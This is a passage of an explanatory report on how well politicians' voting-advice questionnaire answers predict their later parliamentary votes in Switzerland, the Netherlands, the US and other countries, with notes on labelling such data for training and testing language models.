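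Candidates may choose a weak answer for different reasons. Some hardly care about the subject. Others have a firm but conditional view, such as supporting a lower voting age only for local elections. If they are elected and vote against a bill without that condition, the data will show a changed position even though their opinion has stayed the same.

### Other influences on the congruence rate

To separate the influences from one another, both teams used logistic regression. This method estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a congruent vote while the other factors stay the same. Odds mean the same here as in the ORPO loss, so an 80 percent chance means odds of 4. The estimates convert into these effects on the odds of keeping a position:

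| Factor | 2009 paper | 2014 study |
|---|---|---|
| The party group votes against the member's answer | Divided by 40 | Divided by 54 |
| The answer was strong | Not included | Multiplied by 3.5 |
| The public can see how each member voted | Multiplied by 1.6 | Not included |
| The member already sat in parliament | Multiplied by 1.3 | No clear effect |
| The vote concerns a core issue of the party | Multiplied by 1.3 | No clear effect |
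| The member belongs to a centre party | Multiplied by 0.66 | Lower, on a different scale |
| The canton has at most four seats | No clear effect of canton size | Multiplied by 1.7, on weak evidence |

These effects are modest, except for those of the party group and the strength of the answer. If a member has an 80 percent chance of keeping a position in an unpublished vote, publication raises it to about 86 percent.

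The National Council recorded all its votes electronically in those years but published only about a third of them, and members knew in advance which ones. Members may keep their word more often when voters can check. The chamber published some votes automatically and others because at least 30 members requested it, and Schwarz and colleagues point out that members may instead be requesting publication when they already intend to keep a promise. The question had lost much of its practical importance by 2014, when *Mining Democracy*, by Etter, Herzen and colleagues, described all votes in the National Council as public.

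Experienced members may keep their positions more often because their views are settled or because they can resist pressure better than newcomers. The 2014 estimate is in the same direction but is too uncertain to confirm the pattern.

The studies may disagree about core issues because they defined them differently. In 2009 the researchers sorted the questions into eight policy areas and treated the three on which a party's candidates answered most alike as its core issues. This measures unity at least as much as importance, and members of a united party seldom disagree with their group. Fivaz and colleagues instead used political scientists' judgements of how important each issue was to each party, taken from an international survey, and the effect largely disappeared. The effect in the 2009 data quite possibly came from agreement within the party rather than the importance of the issue.

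The finding on canton size also changed between versions. The 2009 paper found no effect, but a year later Schwarz and colleagues listed canton size among six influences, with more changes of position outside the smallest electoral districts. The 2014 estimate for cantons with up to four seats only just agrees with the 2010 article. The usual explanation for such an effect is that voters in a small canton have fewer members to keep track of.

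Neither team found that age, sex, language region or the legal importance of the vote made a difference. Fivaz and colleagues also found no clear effect from the time since the questionnaire, so the answers do not seem to go out of date quickly within a four-year term.

### When the party group votes the other way

The party group's vote has by far the largest influence on whether members vote in line with their smartvote answers. In the 2009 data, when most of the group voted against a member's answer, the member did too in roughly two thirds of cases. Members rarely switched when the group agreed with their answer.

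Schwarz and colleagues estimated a coefficient of −3.69 for this factor. In a logistic regression, a coefficient describes a change in the logarithm of the odds, so the effect on the odds themselves is:

$$\text{odds when the group disagrees} = \text{odds when it agrees} \times e^{-3.69} \approx \frac{\text{odds when it agrees}}{40}$$

Take a member who has a 95 percent chance of keeping a position that the group shares. The odds are 95 divided by 5, or 19. If the group votes the other way, the odds fall to 19 divided by 40, or 0.475. To turn odds back into a probability, one divides them by themselves plus one:

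$$\frac{0.475}{1 + 0.475} \approx 0.32$$

The member now has a 68 percent chance of switching position, which fits the finding that about two thirds switch. Schwarz and colleagues describe a change of mind as "some 40 times more likely" in this situation. The odds do rise that much, but the probability of switching in the example rises about fourteenfold, from 5 to 68 percent.

The 2014 study has a larger error at the same point. Fivaz and colleagues write that the odds of a change are "about 500 times higher" when the group disagrees, but their coefficient is −3.98, which makes the odds about 54 times higher ($e^{3.98} \approx 54$). The member in the example would keep the position 26 percent of the time with a factor of 54, but less than 4 percent of the time with a factor of 500. In the 2009 data, about a third of the members in this situation kept their position.

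A rough calculation suggests that disagreement with the group accounts for most of the changes. Suppose members switch in 5 percent of cases when the group agrees with them and 67 percent when it does not. For the overall rate to be 15 percent, about 16 of every 100 answers must conflict with the group's later vote. Those 16 answers produce around 11 changes, and the other 84 produce about four.

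Both teams determined the group's position from the vote itself, not from what its members had said before the election. A member can therefore count as disagreeing with the group because the whole group changed course. For this reason, the results do not establish that the typical switcher is a dissenter who adopts the group's position after the election. Schwarz and colleagues lean towards that reading when they warn voters that a candidate far from the party's positions is less likely to keep their own.

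A hypothetical centre party has 30 members, of whom 20 answered "yes" to a question and 10 answered "no". The party then makes a deal with its partners, and 25 of the 30 vote "no". All 20 who had answered "yes" now count as being at odds with their group. If the 10 opponents vote as they answered, 15 of the 20 must have switched. That share, three quarters, is close to the one in the real data, even though all 20 held their party's majority view during the campaign.

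The published results do not show how many of the changes were individual and how many were collective, which matters to anyone who wants to represent a party as a whole. If individual dissenters give in and vote with their party, its votes become more uniform than its candidates' answers, but the majority position stays the same. A collective change puts the party's votes on the opposite side from most of its candidates' answers.

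### Peer pressure, weak preferences and strategic answers

Schwarz and colleagues consider three possible reasons why members vote with their group and against their own answers: peer pressure, weak preferences and strategic answering. They leave open which matters most.

Peer pressure need not involve threats, since members work with the same colleagues for years and may come to share their views. Fivaz and colleagues add that the incentives change on election day. During the campaign, a distinct profile helps a candidate compete for personal votes. In parliament, a party has more influence if its members vote together, so they have reason to give up some of the positions they hold alone.

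The FDP and the Christian Democrats have the lowest congruence rates, although their members traditionally have more freedom than Social Democrats or members of the People's Party. If peer pressure were the main cause, one might expect more changes in the stricter parties. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that centrist members may have weaker preferences on more issues and so find it easier to follow the group.

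Members dropped weak positions about four times as often as strong ones, which partly supports this explanation. But weak preferences cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect of the party group remained very large when Fivaz and colleagues compared answers of equal strength. Even members who had answered with a firm "yes" were much more likely to vote "no" if their group did. The questionnaire measures strength in only two steps, and some members who gave a firm "yes" must have cared less than others, but that is unlikely to account for a factor of 54.

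The third possibility is that the answer never reflected the candidate's view. Some Swiss parties give their candidates guidelines for filling in the questionnaire. In a survey of candidates cited by Fivaz and colleagues, 10 percent said they had followed such instructions to a considerable extent, and another 45 percent said they had done so at least partly, on a few specific questions. Candidates may be reluctant to admit that they copied their party's answers, so the true shares could be higher.

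Party guidelines probably raise the congruence rate, because a candidate who copies the party's answer and later votes with the party group appears consistent regardless of their private views. Guidelines also hide disagreement within a party. They don't explain well why some members contradicted their group's later vote, unless the group itself had abandoned the recommended position.

If a candidate adjusts answers to please voters, those answers may well conflict with what the party group does later. Etter and colleagues, computer scientists at the Swiss university EPFL, tested how much a candidate could gain this way, using the smartvote answers of 2,985 candidates and about 229,000 voters from the 2011 election.

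They first condensed the candidates' answers to 32 questions into a two-dimensional political map. They then looked for a spot near the centre with many voters but few candidates. They converted that spot back into 32 answers, rounded each to the nearest one smartvote allows, and added an invented candidate with those answers to the real ones. A candidate needs only the other candidates' answers to do this, and smartvote publishes them.

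The invented candidate appeared among the top 50 recommendations for more than 100,000 voters, about twice as many as the most recommended real candidate. The simpler method of giving the median answer to every question worked poorly. Smartvote has since changed its matching formula, so an invented candidate built the same way might be less successful now. The experiment shows that candidates have an incentive to tailor their answers, but Etter and colleagues did not look for real candidates who had done so.

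If many members had invented popular positions and then ignored them, the congruence rate would be lower. Fivaz and colleagues argue that strategic answers are a problem for representation only if the member later votes differently. This is reasonable if the answer is a promise, since the voter gets what the candidate offered. But if the answer is supposed to express a belief, a strategic answer is false even if the member votes in line with it for four years.

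### Predicting votes from the whole questionnaire

Matching individual questions to votes leaves most of the voting record unused. Etter and colleagues tried to use far more of it by predicting votes on other subjects from a member's whole set of answers. They collected 2,494 votes by 181 members of the National Council between December 2011 and December 2013.

For each vote, researchers trained a simple statistical model on 90 percent of the members to predict a "yes" from their smartvote answers, then used it to predict how the remaining 10 percent had voted. They repeated this with a different tenth held out each time. The predictions were over 85 percent accurate for more than 90 percent of the votes, and at least 95 percent accurate for close to half.

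They then selected the 1,000 most predictable votes and compared each member's predicted votes with the actual ones. The typical member departed from the prediction in 0.3 percent of votes, and the member with the largest discrepancy did so in 3.75 percent. Etter and colleagues conclude that the typical member votes in line with their advertised opinions 99.7 percent of the time.

This figure and the much lower 86 percent measure different things. The researchers chose the most predictable votes, which excluded many in which members behaved unexpectedly. Some votes are also easy to predict because nearly everyone votes the same way.

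A more basic problem is that the statistical models learned from the votes they were supposed to check. Suppose every Christian Democrat had told smartvote they supported a proposal and then voted against it. The model would learn that people with Christian Democratic answers vote "no" on this proposal, predict a "no" for each of them, and find no discrepancy. The method of Schwarz and colleagues, by contrast, would give the party a congruence rate of zero for that vote.

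Etter and colleagues measured whether members vote like colleagues who gave similar answers. Their result still shows that the questionnaire sorts politicians into groups that later vote together. Someone who knows how most of a group voted can use the remaining members' answers to predict their votes very accurately, but the answers alone do not show which way a group will vote.

The same study contains some evidence that serving in parliament makes politicians form tighter groups. Three dimensions accounted for 58 percent of the variation in candidates' answers and 66 percent of the variation in members' votes. On the two-dimensional maps, members formed much more distinct clusters than candidates, which Etter and colleagues attribute mainly to coalitions in parliament. The comparison is loose, since most of the candidates never won a seat and the votes covered many subjects not in the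 questionnaire. The result is still consistent with the finding that members tend to give up positions their party group does not share.

### More recent checks

The detailed studies end in 2009 and 2013. Smartvote has published a comparison of answers and votes for the 2019 to 2023 parliament, the term in which the National Council voted on the voting age. It describes the result as "(mostly) a match" and says agreement is significantly higher than people often assume, though it acknowledges deviations. This conclusion is in line with the older research. But the summary gives no congruence rate, so readers cannot tell from it whether members have become more or less consistent since 2009. Smartvote also has an interest in showing that its questionnaire is a reliable guide.

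The newspaper Südostschweiz made a similar check in the small canton of Glarus. Its *Landratswahlen Glarus* (2026) compares politicians' smartvote promises with their conduct in the cantonal parliament. The journalist Ueli Weber concludes that they usually keep their promises and often have good reasons when they do not. Those reasons have to be judged case by case, which a congruence rate cannot do. It counts a member who abandons a position because circumstances have changed as not congruent, just like one who never meant it.

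Researchers at the University of Zurich are developing a computer-assisted method for finding election promises in political texts such as manifestos and speeches. The method is part of a wider project to help voters assess the work of Swiss members of parliament. These texts would supply promises that politicians chose to make, in addition to their answers to a questionnaire.

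## Dutch parties' answers compared with their votes

In the Swiss studies, candidates answered the questionnaire themselves and later voted under their own names. In the Netherlands, each party gives one official answer to each statement in a voting advice application, and the lower house usually votes by show of hands and records the result by party. A coalition government also forms between the answer and the vote. No party has won a majority since the country introduced proportional representation in 1917, so parties that have just campaigned against each other have to agree on a joint programme.

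The Dutch half of the 2014 study by Fivaz and colleagues covers the parliament elected on 22 November 2006. *Geven en nemen in coalitiebesprekingen* (Septer, Stokman and van der Iest, 2007) reports that a majority required at least three parties. The Christian Democratic CDA, the Labour party PvdA and the smaller ChristenUnie began exploring a coalition in mid-December and published their agreement in early February 2007. The parties therefore answered the questionnaires before they knew whether they would govern, or with whom.

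### Answers from two voting guides

Fivaz and colleagues took the parties' answers from two tools. StemWijzer lets a party agree, disagree or choose neither, while Kieskompas, launched in 2006, has five options from "fully agree" to "fully disagree". The researchers found matching votes for 49 statements. The house often voted on the same subject more than once, so the ten parties cast 1,128 matched votes in total. For each statement, the researchers used the vote each party had cast most often. After leaving out neutral answers, they had 433 pairs of an answer and a typical vote.

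The Swiss half of the study used only good or very good matches between question and vote. In the Dutch half, a coder graded each match from 0 to 100 and kept those graded 50 or higher. A grade of 50 meant an adequate match on a somewhat different issue, 80 a good match with stronger or weaker wording, and 100 a near-perfect match.

### The effect of being in government

The congruence rate depended heavily on whether a party was in government:

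| Parties | Congruence rate | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition | 81.6% | 299 |
| Governing | 51.0% | 134 |
| All | 72.2% | 433 |

The opposition parties' answers matched their votes at close to the Swiss rate of 86.3 percent. The governing parties' answers predicted their votes about as well as a coin toss. The result for governing parties comes from only three parties in one coalition, although Fivaz and colleagues note that it agrees with earlier research on the Dutch parliament.

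They also estimated the effect with logistic regression, as in the Swiss half. Their text gives an odds ratio of about 0.14 for governing parties, while the coefficient in their table, −1.90, works out at 0.15:

$$\text{odds in government} = \text{odds in opposition} \times e^{-1.90} \approx 0.15 \times \text{odds in opposition}$$

The average opposition party voted as it answered 81.6 percent of the time, which is odds of about 4.4. Multiplying those odds by 0.15 gives 0.66, or a probability of 40 percent, for a governing party that is the same in every other respect the model includes. This estimate therefore need not equal the 51 percent that the three actual governing parties reached.

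A party's size and its distance from the political centre had no clear effect once the model controlled for government participation. In Switzerland, by contrast, centre parties kept their positions less often than the left, even though the governing parties had no binding coalition agreement.

The opposition's higher rate is weak evidence that its answers were more sincere. Most of the matched votes were on motions, which typically call on the government to do something. Many motions come from the opposition, and most of those fail. An opposition party can vote for them, consistent with its answers, without paying for the policy or negotiating it with partners. The study covers a single parliament and does not follow any party from opposition into government, so it cannot show how a party's conduct changes when it takes office.

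Fivaz and colleagues attribute the low rate among governing parties mainly to their habit of rejecting opposition proposals even when they agree with the general message. The published counts fit this explanation. Parties that had agreed with a statement later voted "no" in 75 of 223 cases (34 percent), while those that had disagreed voted "yes" in 41 of 210 cases (20 percent). A habit of rejecting proposals would produce this imbalance, because a "no" vote contradicts only an earlier "agree". The support is indirect, since the counts do not separate governing from opposition parties. The counts also imply an overall congruence rate of 73 percent, one point above the published figure.

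### Important issues and close matches

Parties voted in line with their answers more often on issues that mattered more to them. Fivaz and colleagues measured importance on a scale from 0 to 10, using the same expert survey as in the Swiss half. They report in the text that each additional point multiplied the odds of a congruent vote by 1.32, but the coefficient in their table gives 1.27. At the lower figure, a party with a 50 percent chance of keeping its position on a minor issue would have a 77 percent chance on an issue rated five points higher. The experts rated the issues in 2010, more than three years after the election, so they may have judged an issue important to a party partly because the party had fought for it in parliament.

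In the Kieskompas data, parties voted in line with 87 percent of their "fully agree" and "fully disagree" answers and 69 percent of their milder ones. This resembles the Swiss gap between strong and weak answers, but the regression, based on only 196 pairs, found no clear effect of answer strength. Its estimate is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

Parties were also more likely to vote in line with their answers when the match was closer. Fivaz and colleagues describe this effect as small, which is true of a single point on the 100-point scale. But in the models that cover both tools, going from 50 to 100 multiplies the odds of a congruent vote by 2.7 to 4.5. A party with a 60 percent chance of voting in line with its answer when the match is barely adequate would have an 80 to 87 percent chance when the match is nearly perfect. In the model that uses only Kieskompas data, the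 odds rise about twelvefold.

Some of the apparent changes of position therefore probably arose because the party voted on a different proposal from the one in the questionnaire. Looser matching may also explain part of the difference between the Dutch and Swiss rates. Developers who combine answers and votes in one dataset would benefit from keeping the match grade, because they could then give doubtful pairs less weight in training.

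### The CDA's votes on nuclear energy

Before the 2006 election, the CDA said it favoured extending nuclear energy. In parliament, as a governing party, it rejected both the right-wing opposition's motions for more nuclear power and the left-wing opposition's motions for a moratorium on new plants. Fivaz and colleagues infer that the party preferred to leave the matter to the government.

The "no" to more nuclear power has at least three possible explanations, each of which would justify a different label in a dataset:

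| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|
| The party changed its position | It supports a moratorium, or announces that it has changed its mind | Opposes more nuclear power from this date |
| It made a coalition bargain | The coalition agreement settles the issue, and the partners vote the same way | Favours nuclear power but accepts the coalition's line |
| It followed a procedural habit | It rejects opposition motions on many subjects, including ones it agrees with | Supports the government; the vote reveals no position on nuclear power |

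A changed position is the least likely explanation, because a party that had turned against nuclear power would have had good reason to support the moratorium. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether they resulted from a bargain or a habit, and both may have played a part. Once a coalition has settled a question, its members have an incentive to reject every motion that reopens it, whichever side proposes it.

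A congruence rate cannot show any of this. Suppose a researcher matches the CDA's answer with two motions for more nuclear power and one for a moratorium, then classifies the party by the most common result. The party contradicted its answer twice and followed it once, so it counts as having abandoned its position. If the researcher had used one motion for nuclear power and two for a moratorium, the same conduct would count as keeping it.

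The safest label for the vote would record that the CDA, while in government, voted against an opposition motion for more nuclear power. The dataset could store the party's questionnaire answer separately, with its own date. If a developer shortened the label to "opposes nuclear power", a model trained on it would learn to argue in the CDA's name against a policy the party had supported in its campaign.

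The problem also affects tests of existing models. *Uncovering political bias in large language models* compares models' voting predictions with the recorded votes of 15 Dutch parties on 2,701 motions. In such a test, a model that favoured nuclear power would agree with the CDA on the moratorium and disagree with it on the other motions, even though the model and the party had stated the same view.

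Votes may also show little about how coalition partners differ. *Government vs opposition voting in the Finnish parliament Eduskunta* (Pajala, 2013) considers it justified to assume that governing parties in a parliamentary system almost always vote together. A model trained on such votes could easily learn to treat two rival parties as one while they govern together.

### Strategic answers

The questionnaire answers also have weaknesses. Fivaz and colleagues report that Dutch parties have openly admitted to answering strategically, which the media discussed widely. The CDA's *Handreiking deelname stemwijzers* (2021), a guide for its local branches, explains how to make the party the top match for as many voters as possible in municipal elections.

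The guide tells branches to follow the party's manifesto first and to think strategically where the manifesto leaves room. StemWijzer awards a point only when voter and party give the same answer, and in the 2021 national election voters chose "neither" least often on each of the 30 statements. The guide therefore recommends choosing "agree" or "disagree" even when the party's view is qualified, and giving the qualification in the written explanation.

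The guide also advises branches to consider the feeling a statement conveys, because many voters answer quickly. In its example, the statement calls for halving child poverty within four years, and the guide recommends "agree" even though an imaginary manifesto promises only to reduce it. If the party later voted against a motion to halve child poverty, a study comparing its answers with its votes would record a changed position, although the vote would be compatible with the manifesto.

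Parties can also influence which statements appear. ProDemos (2025), the institute that runs StemWijzer, describes sending parties 60 to 70 draft statements for the 2026 municipal elections. Statements on which all parties agree normally drop out. The CDA guide suggests that a branch with an unpopular minority view check whether it can justify giving the same answer as the other parties, so that the statement drops out. It warns that rivals may attack the party's credibility if the statement stays in. ProDemos checks the answers, but according to the guide the parties have the final say.

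For Kieskompas, the guide recommends answering "fully agree" or "fully disagree" when voters are likely to feel strongly about a statement. An answer chosen this way reflects how strongly the party expects voters to feel more than how committed the party is. If Dutch parties already chose answers this way in 2006, that could help explain why the strength of their answers had no clear effect on their votes. But the guide was written 15 years later for local elections, so it can't show whether they did.

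German parties also departed from their manifestos in their answers to the Wahl-O-Mat questionnaire for the 2017 federal election. *Party positions in voting advice applications and election manifestos* (Flack, 2020), a student thesis, examined six parties and found deviations for every one.

### Manifesto pledges and government policy

Older studies have examined whether governments fulfil their manifesto pledges. Fivaz and colleagues cite fulfilment rates ranging from about 80 percent for single-party governments in Britain to about 50 percent for coalitions in Ireland. *Electoral Consequences of Individual Politicians' Pledge Fulfilment* (Tománková, 2023) cites a rate of 57 percent for the Netherlands, including partly fulfilled pledges.

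The Dutch figure is close to the governing parties' 51 percent congruence rate, but a pledge study measures whether a policy came about, while a congruence study measures how a party voted, even if it lost. An opposition party can vote for all its own proposals and see none of them become law. A governing party can reject an opposition motion and later achieve the same aim through a government bill. It then fulfils its pledge, but its vote on the motion still contradicts its answer.

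The two kinds of study also examine different commitments, since parties choose the topics of a manifesto but not those of a questionnaire. Both still suggest that sharing power makes it harder for parties to act on what they told voters.

Tománková compared an explicit promise by Czech candidates with their later votes as deputies. Before the 2013 election, a civic initiative asked candidates to promise to vote for nine specific anti-corruption bills. Of the 200 deputies elected, 165 had signed. Among 124 deputies who ran again in 2017, signers had opposed the bills less often than non-signers. This does not show that the promise changed their votes, because candidates who already supported the bills were probably more willing to sign. Voters did react to the promise itself, since deputies who broke it lost preferential votes, while those who voted against the bills without having signed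 did not.

### Evidence from other European countries

Fivaz and colleagues mention a 2010 study by Škop that found significantly lower congruence in the Czech Republic than in Switzerland or the Netherlands. Škop suggested that parties in young democracies may be less reliable. Bílek's later study, *Why Senators in the Czech Republic do not fulfill their Pre-Electoral Pledges?*, compared senators' answers on the voting advice application KohoVolit.eu with 21,951 individual votes from 2014 to 2016 and concluded that senators kept their pledges "to a considerable extent". Media attention and the prominence of a topic affected whether they kept them. The two Czech studies cover different periods, and the Senate result may not apply to the lower house, so they are weak evidence for or against Škop's explanation.

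*Disconnect between the public face and the voting behavior of political representatives* (Andersen and Coscia, 2026) reports the most discouraging result, from Denmark. It covers the elections of 2011, 2015, 2019 and 2022 and the parliaments that followed. Andersen and Coscia built one network linking politicians who gave similar questionnaire answers and another linking those who voted alike. They used each network to calculate an ideological score for every politician, then measured the distance between the two sets of scores. Shifts relative to like-minded colleagues counted for more than shifts relative to distant opponents.

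For comparison, the researchers randomly shuffled the scores among the politicians. The real distance between answers and votes was larger than expected from the shuffled scores, and the difference was statistically significant in almost all cases. Taken literally, this means that politicians' positions in the questionnaire and in parliament differed more than they would by chance.

The researchers did not match votes to questions, so the result does not mean that Danish politicians broke most of their promises. Coscia points out in *Is What Politicians Do Similar to What they Say?* that nobody asked candidates about COVID in 2019, although the pandemic dominated politics from early 2020. Politicians could keep every declared position and still end up with different allies if parliament spent much of its time on other subjects. Coscia calls the results very preliminary and plans to repeat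 the analysis using only votes that resemble a question.

*Was taugt der Wahl-O-Mat?* (Graichen, 2021) compared German parties' answers to the Wahl-O-Mat questionnaire with other measures of their positions and with the coalitions they formed, but not with their votes, across 40 federal and state elections from 2002 to 2017. The answers often agreed closely with the other measures, although they placed the parties further apart because the Wahl-O-Mat favours statements that divide them. They were also better than the other measures at explaining which coalitions formed. Questionnaire answers can therefore help predict which parties will govern together, even if, as in the Netherlands, they predict little about how those parties will vote in government.

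## US candidates' survey answers and votes in Congress

American politicians, unlike Dutch parties, answer pre-election questionnaires individually and vote under their own names in Congress. In most studies, researchers reduce each politician's answers to one number on a left-right scale, do the same with the votes, and check whether the two numbers agree. The answers separate Democrats from Republicans almost perfectly. Researchers disagree about how well they predict differences within a party, such as which newly elected Republicans will vote as moderates.

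### Project Vote Smart's candidate survey

The main studies use a survey by Project Vote Smart, an organisation that gives voters information about candidates. Every election year, it tries to survey all candidates for president, Congress, governor and the state legislatures on subjects such as abortion, taxes, guns, immigration and defence. In 2008 it renamed the survey from the National Political Awareness Test to the Political Courage Test. Unlike smartvote, Project Vote Smart repeats a core set of questions at every election, so researchers can compare a candidate's answers over several years.

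For most questions, candidates mark the policies they support from a list. Questions about taxes and spending offer six options, from "greatly increase" to "eliminate".

Many politicians do not take part in the surveys. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2022), in *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress*, analysed the surveys from 1996 to 2008. About 28 percent of the members who served in the House between 1997 and the start of 2011 had completed the survey at least twice. According to earlier research they cite, respondents resembled other candidates in the partisanship of their districts and the closeness of their races, but spent less on their campaigns.

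For each pair of consecutive elections from 1996 to 2006, the researchers had well over 100 candidates who answered the survey both times, but only about 30 answered in both 2006 and 2008. One likely reason for declining is that the answers are public, so an opponent can quote them in a later campaign. Candidates who disagree with their own party may have the most to lose by answering. If they decline more often than others, the survey is missing many of the people whose answers would reveal most about divisions within the parties. House members who answered at least twice had slightly more polarised voting records than the House as a whole, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

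Candidates who take part usually answer most of the questions. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder report in the *Online Appendix* to the later published version of the paper that 58 percent of surveys had an answer to every question that appeared in all seven election years. The researchers excluded the 11 percent of surveys with at least a third of these answers missing, because they worried that candidates who skipped many questions would look more moderate than they were.

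### Turning answers and votes into left-right scores

The simplest score is the percentage of a candidate's choices that are conservative. Moskowitz and colleagues identify the conservative choice on each policy by comparing the two parties' candidates. If 80 percent of Republicans and 30 percent of Democrats support a tax cut, supporting it is the conservative choice. A candidate who makes the conservative choice on six of ten policies scores 60 percent. Votes can be scored the same way. The drawback is that a policy on which the parties barely differ counts as much as one that divides them completely.

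Researchers more often use NOMINATE, a family of methods that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed for votes in Congress. These methods place each member on a line from −1, the most liberal position, to 1, the most conservative. Each vote is a choice between current policy, at point $a$ on the line, and the policy that would result if the bill passed, at point $b$. A member at point $x$ tends to vote for whichever is closer. Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, give a simplified version of this model:

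$$P(\text{yes}) = P\left((x-a)^2 - (x-b)^2 + \varepsilon > 0\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a random amount that allows for the occasional surprising vote. (In the published formula the two distances are the other way round, which would make members prefer the more distant policy.)

Suppose current policy is at 0.2 and a bill would move it to 0.6. For a member at 0.5, the squared distance to current policy is 0.09 and the squared distance to the bill is 0.01. The first minus the second is positive, so the member will probably vote "yes". For a member at 0.1, the difference is 0.01 minus 0.25, which is negative, so a "no" is more likely. The dividing line, which researchers call the cutpoint, is at 0.4, halfway between the two policies.

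The program estimates these positions using only a table of "yes" and "no" votes. It searches for the positions and cutpoints that make those votes most probable. Members who usually vote together end up close to each other on the line.

Moskowitz and colleagues gave the same program survey answers instead of votes. Each completed survey became one row of the table, so the Republican Mike Pence, who answered in 2002, 2004 and 2008, had three rows. They split each six-option question into six "yes" or "no" choices. The program builds the survey and vote scales from different data, so a score of 0.3 on one does not mean the same as 0.3 on the other. Researchers can still check whether politicians with more conservative answers also have more conservative votes.

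A question or vote that splits perfectly along party lines doesn't help distinguish members of the same party. If every Republican votes "yes" and every Democrat "no", moderate Republicans look the same as the most conservative ones. Moskowitz and colleagues therefore checked the survey's cutpoints. Many questions had near-unanimous answers, but the cutpoints of the rest were spread fairly evenly along the scale, so the survey includes questions that divide each party.

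### How a high overall correlation can hide a low one within parties

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 when one set predicts the other perfectly along a straight line and 0 when there is no such relationship. The following numbers are invented:

| Member | Conservative survey answers | Conservative votes |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat 1 | 10% | 20% |
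| Democrat 2 | 20% | 5% |
| Democrat 3 | 30% | 20% |
| Republican 1 | 70% | 80% |
| Republican 2 | 80% | 95% |
| Republican 3 | 90% | 80% |

Across all six members the correlation is 0.95, because every Republican has higher numbers than every Democrat in both columns. Within each party the correlation is exactly 0, and the member with the most conservative answers votes just like the one with the most liberal answers. These votes could be predicted as well from party alone as from the whole survey.

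The same problem can affect a test of a language model that simulates politicians. The model's predictions may correlate strongly with real votes even if they are based only on each politician's party. A test of individual simulation therefore needs to compare the model's predictions with predictions made from party alone, as the Swiss test by Yuan and colleagues did.

### Six measures of candidates' positions

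Tausanovitch and Warshaw tested how closely six existing measures of American candidates' ideology agree. They compared Project Vote Smart's survey with votes in a state legislature, Twitter followers, campaign donors, voters' perceptions and experts' ratings.

The measures typically assigned more than 95 percent of candidates to the correct party. Within the parties they agreed much less. The survey's correlations with the other five were:

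| Other measure | Among Democrats | Among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in a state legislature | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Twitter followers | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Campaign donors | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Voters' perceptions | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Experts' ratings | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The correlations with state votes suggest that declared positions are informative about votes. But they are not fully independent evidence, because the state scores rely on the same survey to put legislators from different states on one scale.

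Across all pairs of the six measures, the average within-party correlation was 0.57 for Democrats and 0.42 for Republicans. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, here 33 percent for Democrats and 18 percent for Republicans. Tausanovitch and Warshaw suggest that donors, Twitter users and questionnaires may each capture something different about a politician, or that all six measures may reflect the same ideology with a great deal of error.

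They then used the measures to predict House votes between 2001 and 2012. For candidates who had not yet served in the House, they used each measure from before the election to predict votes in the following two-year Congress. The baseline was a prediction from party alone. Among the new members with survey scores, party alone correctly predicted 93.4 percent of votes. Adding the survey score raised this to 93.9 percent, eliminating 7.3 percent of the baseline's errors.

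This gain is small, but it could not have been very large. When Tausanovitch and Warshaw predicted members' votes from NOMINATE scores, which researchers calculate from votes, they eliminated only 15 percent of the errors. The best possible ranking of members on a single left-right line eliminated 19 percent. The survey achieved about half the improvement of a score built from votes, but this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of members. The survey result is also uncertain because it rests on just 39 cases, each a single member in a single Congress.

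Tausanovitch and Warshaw also correlated the pre-election measures with members' later NOMINATE scores. No measure explained more than about a third of the variation within a party (a correlation of at most about 0.58). They conclude that voters will find it very difficult to predict what candidates will do if elected.

### Stronger evidence for the survey

Moskowitz and colleagues report much higher figures for the same survey. Survey scores and NOMINATE scores had an overall correlation of 0.91. Within parties, the correlation was 0.79 for Democrats and 0.71 for Republicans, so the answers accounted for roughly 62 and 51 percent of the variation in vote scores. Judging by these figures, the survey provides a good deal of information about who is moderate.

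The difference probably has several causes. Tausanovitch and Warshaw's forecasting test includes only newcomers to the House, who answered the survey before casting any votes there. Moskowitz and colleagues also include sitting members, who know how they have voted and have good reason to answer consistently with their record. The Moskowitz study uses a version of NOMINATE that gives each politician one score for a whole career, which smooths out unusual years. It also has 868 pairs of scores, while the other test has 39 cases.

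Both findings can be right, because sitting members' answers seem to describe their voting records well, but newcomers' answers predict their votes less reliably. This matters for training data because most candidates have never held the office they seek.

### Separating party influence from members' own views

If two members of different parties hold the same opinions but vote differently, their parties may be the reason. This is hard to establish from votes alone, because members of a party vote together both when they agree and when their leaders press them to. A survey measures their opinions separately from their votes.

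In *The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2001) studied votes in three Congresses between 1993 and 1999. They used answers to the 1996 and 1998 surveys to measure House members' own preferences, then looked for differences between the parties' votes that those preferences could not explain. Both party and preferences helped predict votes, but party had an independent effect in only about 40 percent of roll calls.

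The effect was most common in close votes, procedural votes and votes on issues central to the parties. It was least common on matters of conscience such as abortion, and on issues that did not fit the usual left-right division, such as gun control and affirmative action. A member's vote on abortion is therefore probably better evidence of personal opinion than a vote on the rules of debate, so a developer using votes as training data could label each vote by type.

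The estimate of 40 percent depends on how well the survey measured members' private preferences. The estimate would be too low if members copied their party's line in the survey, because part of the party's influence would already be in their answers. If the survey missed real differences of opinion between Democrats and Republicans, some of those differences would look like party influence, and the estimate would be too high. Members may also have adjusted their answers to match votes they had already cast, since the first of the three Congresses ended before the 1996 survey.

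Other researchers have tried to measure party influence without a survey, but they disagree about how. *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, which covers the House from 1877 to 1999, argues that an earlier method was biased towards finding party effects, and so introduces a new one.

### Polarisation in answers and in votes

Members' votes in Congress have moved further apart since the 1970s. Moskowitz and colleagues used Project Vote Smart's candidate survey to find out whether politicians had changed their views or voters had replaced moderates with more extreme politicians. Their main analysis includes only questions that the survey asked in every election from 1996 to 2008, so candidates' scores can change only if their answers change.

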